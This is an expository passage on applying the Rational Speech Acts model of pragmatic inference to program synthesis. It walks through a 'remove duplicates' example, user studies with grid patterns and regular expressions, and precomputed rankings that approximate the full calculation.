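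Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, explain the model with three cartoon faces: one bare, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If a speaker says "glasses", most listeners pick the face with only glasses, because the speaker could have said "hat" to mean the face with both. The numbers are the same as for "remove duplicates".

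S₁ serves as P(description | program), the factor in Bayes' rule that Wong and colleagues had to learn from solved tasks. RSA calculates it from the table, without any data about how people write. The result still depends on the prior. If three-quarters of users wanted to drop every repeated value, multiplying by the prior in the last step would give 3/4 × 1/3 for that reading and 1/4 × 1 for the other, so the two would be equally likely.

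The result also depends on which phrases are in the table and how much effort they take to use. If the table also includes "keep one copy of each value", which fits only the first reading, both kinds of speaker have a clearer phrase available. Each then says "remove duplicates" with probability 1/3, and the pragmatic listener again assigns probability 1/2 to each reading. If speakers are instead half as willing to use the longer phrase in the original table, someone who wants to drop every repeated value uses either phrase with probability 1/2, and the probability the listener assigns to keeping one copy falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

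### Pragmatic synthesis from examples

The main studies of RSA in program synthesis use examples, not sentences, as the "utterances." The same reasoning applies because users choose examples as well as words, and a synthesizer can draw inferences from a user's choice of one example over another.

*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of four cells. The program is an unbroken line of filled cells, and the user shows that the two middle cells are filled. Four lines fit: the two middle cells alone, the first three, the last three and all four. A literal listener gives each a 25% probability. The pragmatic listener gives 31% to the two middle cells alone, since a user who wanted a longer line would probably have marked its ends. The next candidate gets 28%, so the margin is small but enough to choose the right line.

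Their main experiment had 17,976 possible patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. Each of 48 participants saw a pattern and placed symbols on an empty grid, one at a time, until the synthesizer guessed it. On average, participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic synthesizer than with the literal one, and 77% found it easier to use. Several participants described marking opposite corners to show how big the pattern was. With the literal synthesizer, they also had to place pebbles outside the pattern to show where it stopped.

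A simpler method may provide much of this benefit. In a simulation with an ideal user, the pragmatic synthesizer needed 3.34 symbols on average, while one that just preferred patterns with fewer animals needed 3.8.

Vaithilingam and colleagues applied the idea to regular expressions. Their 30 participants tried to convey expressions made from 0s and 1s by typing strings that matched. When participants could give only matching strings, the pragmatic synthesizer found the right expression in 57 of 60 tasks (95%), while the literal synthesizer found it in 29 (48%).

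The literal synthesizer struggled because the search space included `[01]*`, which matches every string of 0s and 1s, so no example of a matching string can rule it out. Suppose a user wants strings that end in 0 and types 0000 and 0010 as examples. Both `[01]*` and an expression that requires a final 0 fit these examples. The pragmatic synthesizer prefers the stricter expression, because someone who wanted to accept everything could also have typed strings that end in 1.

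Participants who could also give strings to reject succeeded about equally often with both synthesizers, in 59 of 60 tasks with the pragmatic one and 58 with the literal one. So pragmatic inference mostly saved people from having to think of counterexamples. It also let them give fewer examples, with a median over the entire study of two per task, compared with five for the literal synthesizer.

The comparison somewhat favors the pragmatic synthesizer, because the literal one chose at random among all the expressions that fit, while real synthesizers usually rank their candidates. The researchers couldn't use the common rule of choosing the shortest program, since it would always have selected `[01]*`, but a better ranking might have narrowed the gap.

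### Replacing the calculation with a ranking

The regular-expression study used a search space of only 350 programs. RSA has to compare every program with every possible example, and the work grows with the square of the number of programs. For Python, the table of these comparisons would be too large to write out.

Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, split each program into separate choices, such as the left edge, right edge and colour of a grid pattern. The synthesizer applies RSA to each choice on its own, which is fast because each has only a few options. This worked about as well as the full calculation on examples from an ideal simulated user, but worse on examples from people. A version that used a neural network to estimate the probabilities did even worse on the examples from people. However, those people had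 been working with the full calculation and may have adapted to it.

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, do the slow computation in advance. They simulate many conversations between a pragmatic speaker and a pragmatic listener, then combine the listener's rankings of programs into one fixed ranking of all the programs. When a user gives examples, an ordinary synthesizer finds programs that fit them and returns the highest-ranked one.

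In a test with eight participants and 3,500 regular expressions, the ranking led to the right expression 93.75% of the time, compared with 65.63% for the literal synthesizer. The researchers also replayed the examples people had typed for the pragmatic synthesizers in the two earlier user studies. They tried two ways of building the ranking. One starts with a random list and swaps pairs of programs in the wrong order, and the other trains a neural network to score programs.

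| Synthesizer | Regular expressions | Grid patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| Ranking built by swapping pairs | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Ranking from a neural network | 28.3% | 86.9% |
| Full RSA calculation | 81.7% | 91.8% |

In both cases, the better ranking came fairly close to full RSA and ran more than 100 times faster. But a different method produced the better ranking in each case, and the other method lost most or much of the benefit. The researchers suggest that the neural network needs a large set of programs to learn from, which only the grid study provided.

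Pu and colleagues prove that, for a single utterance, a fixed ranking puts readings in the same order as the pragmatic listener does, even though the ranking ignores which examples the user chose. Every number in the listener's table is the original 1 or 0, multiplied by one factor for the phrase and another for the reading. When the listener compares readings of the same phrase, the phrase's factor is the same for all of them, so only the reading's factor affects their order.

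In the "remove duplicates" example, a reading's factor is 1 divided by the sum of its column in the literal listener's table. The column for keeping one copy sums to 1/2, so its factor is 2. The column for dropping every repeated value sums to 1/2 + 1, so its factor is 2/3. The ratio of the factors is three to one, which again gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Keeping one copy would outrank the other reading for any phrase in the table that fits both readings.

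For a single description, RSA amounts to a preference for readings that are hard to express more clearly. A synthesizer could store that preference in its prior. When the user gives several examples, RSA's ranking of two programs can depend on which examples they chose, so no fixed ranking can reproduce it exactly.

### From examples to sentences

Pu and colleagues' 2020 paper mentions one earlier system, SHRDLURN (2016), that did use ordinary language. It used pragmatic inference to translate users' sentences into programs without first training on labelled sentences. Pu and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that, outside program synthesis, researchers have applied RSA to image descriptions and instructions, usually with a speaker model trained on labelled data from people.

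Sentences are harder to handle than examples in two ways. First, a computer can fill in the table of 1s and 0s for examples by running each program and checking its output, but deciding whether "remove duplicates" fits a program requires a judgement about English. Second, nobody can list every sentence a user might have written, whereas the researchers in the regular-expression study could list every string of up to ten digits. The choice of alternatives matters because adding one phrase to the "remove duplicates" table was enough to cancel the inference.

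In 2020, Li and colleagues observed that systems for translating sentences into queries handled references but not what speakers imply, and they called for larger datasets that label implied meaning. A language model may learn some of these preferences for one reading over another from ordinary text, without calculating them explicitly. Such preferences can also mislead a synthesizer. In the SpecFix case of the "repeating" connections, all of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed the reading that RSA favours for "remove duplicates", but the user meant the other one.
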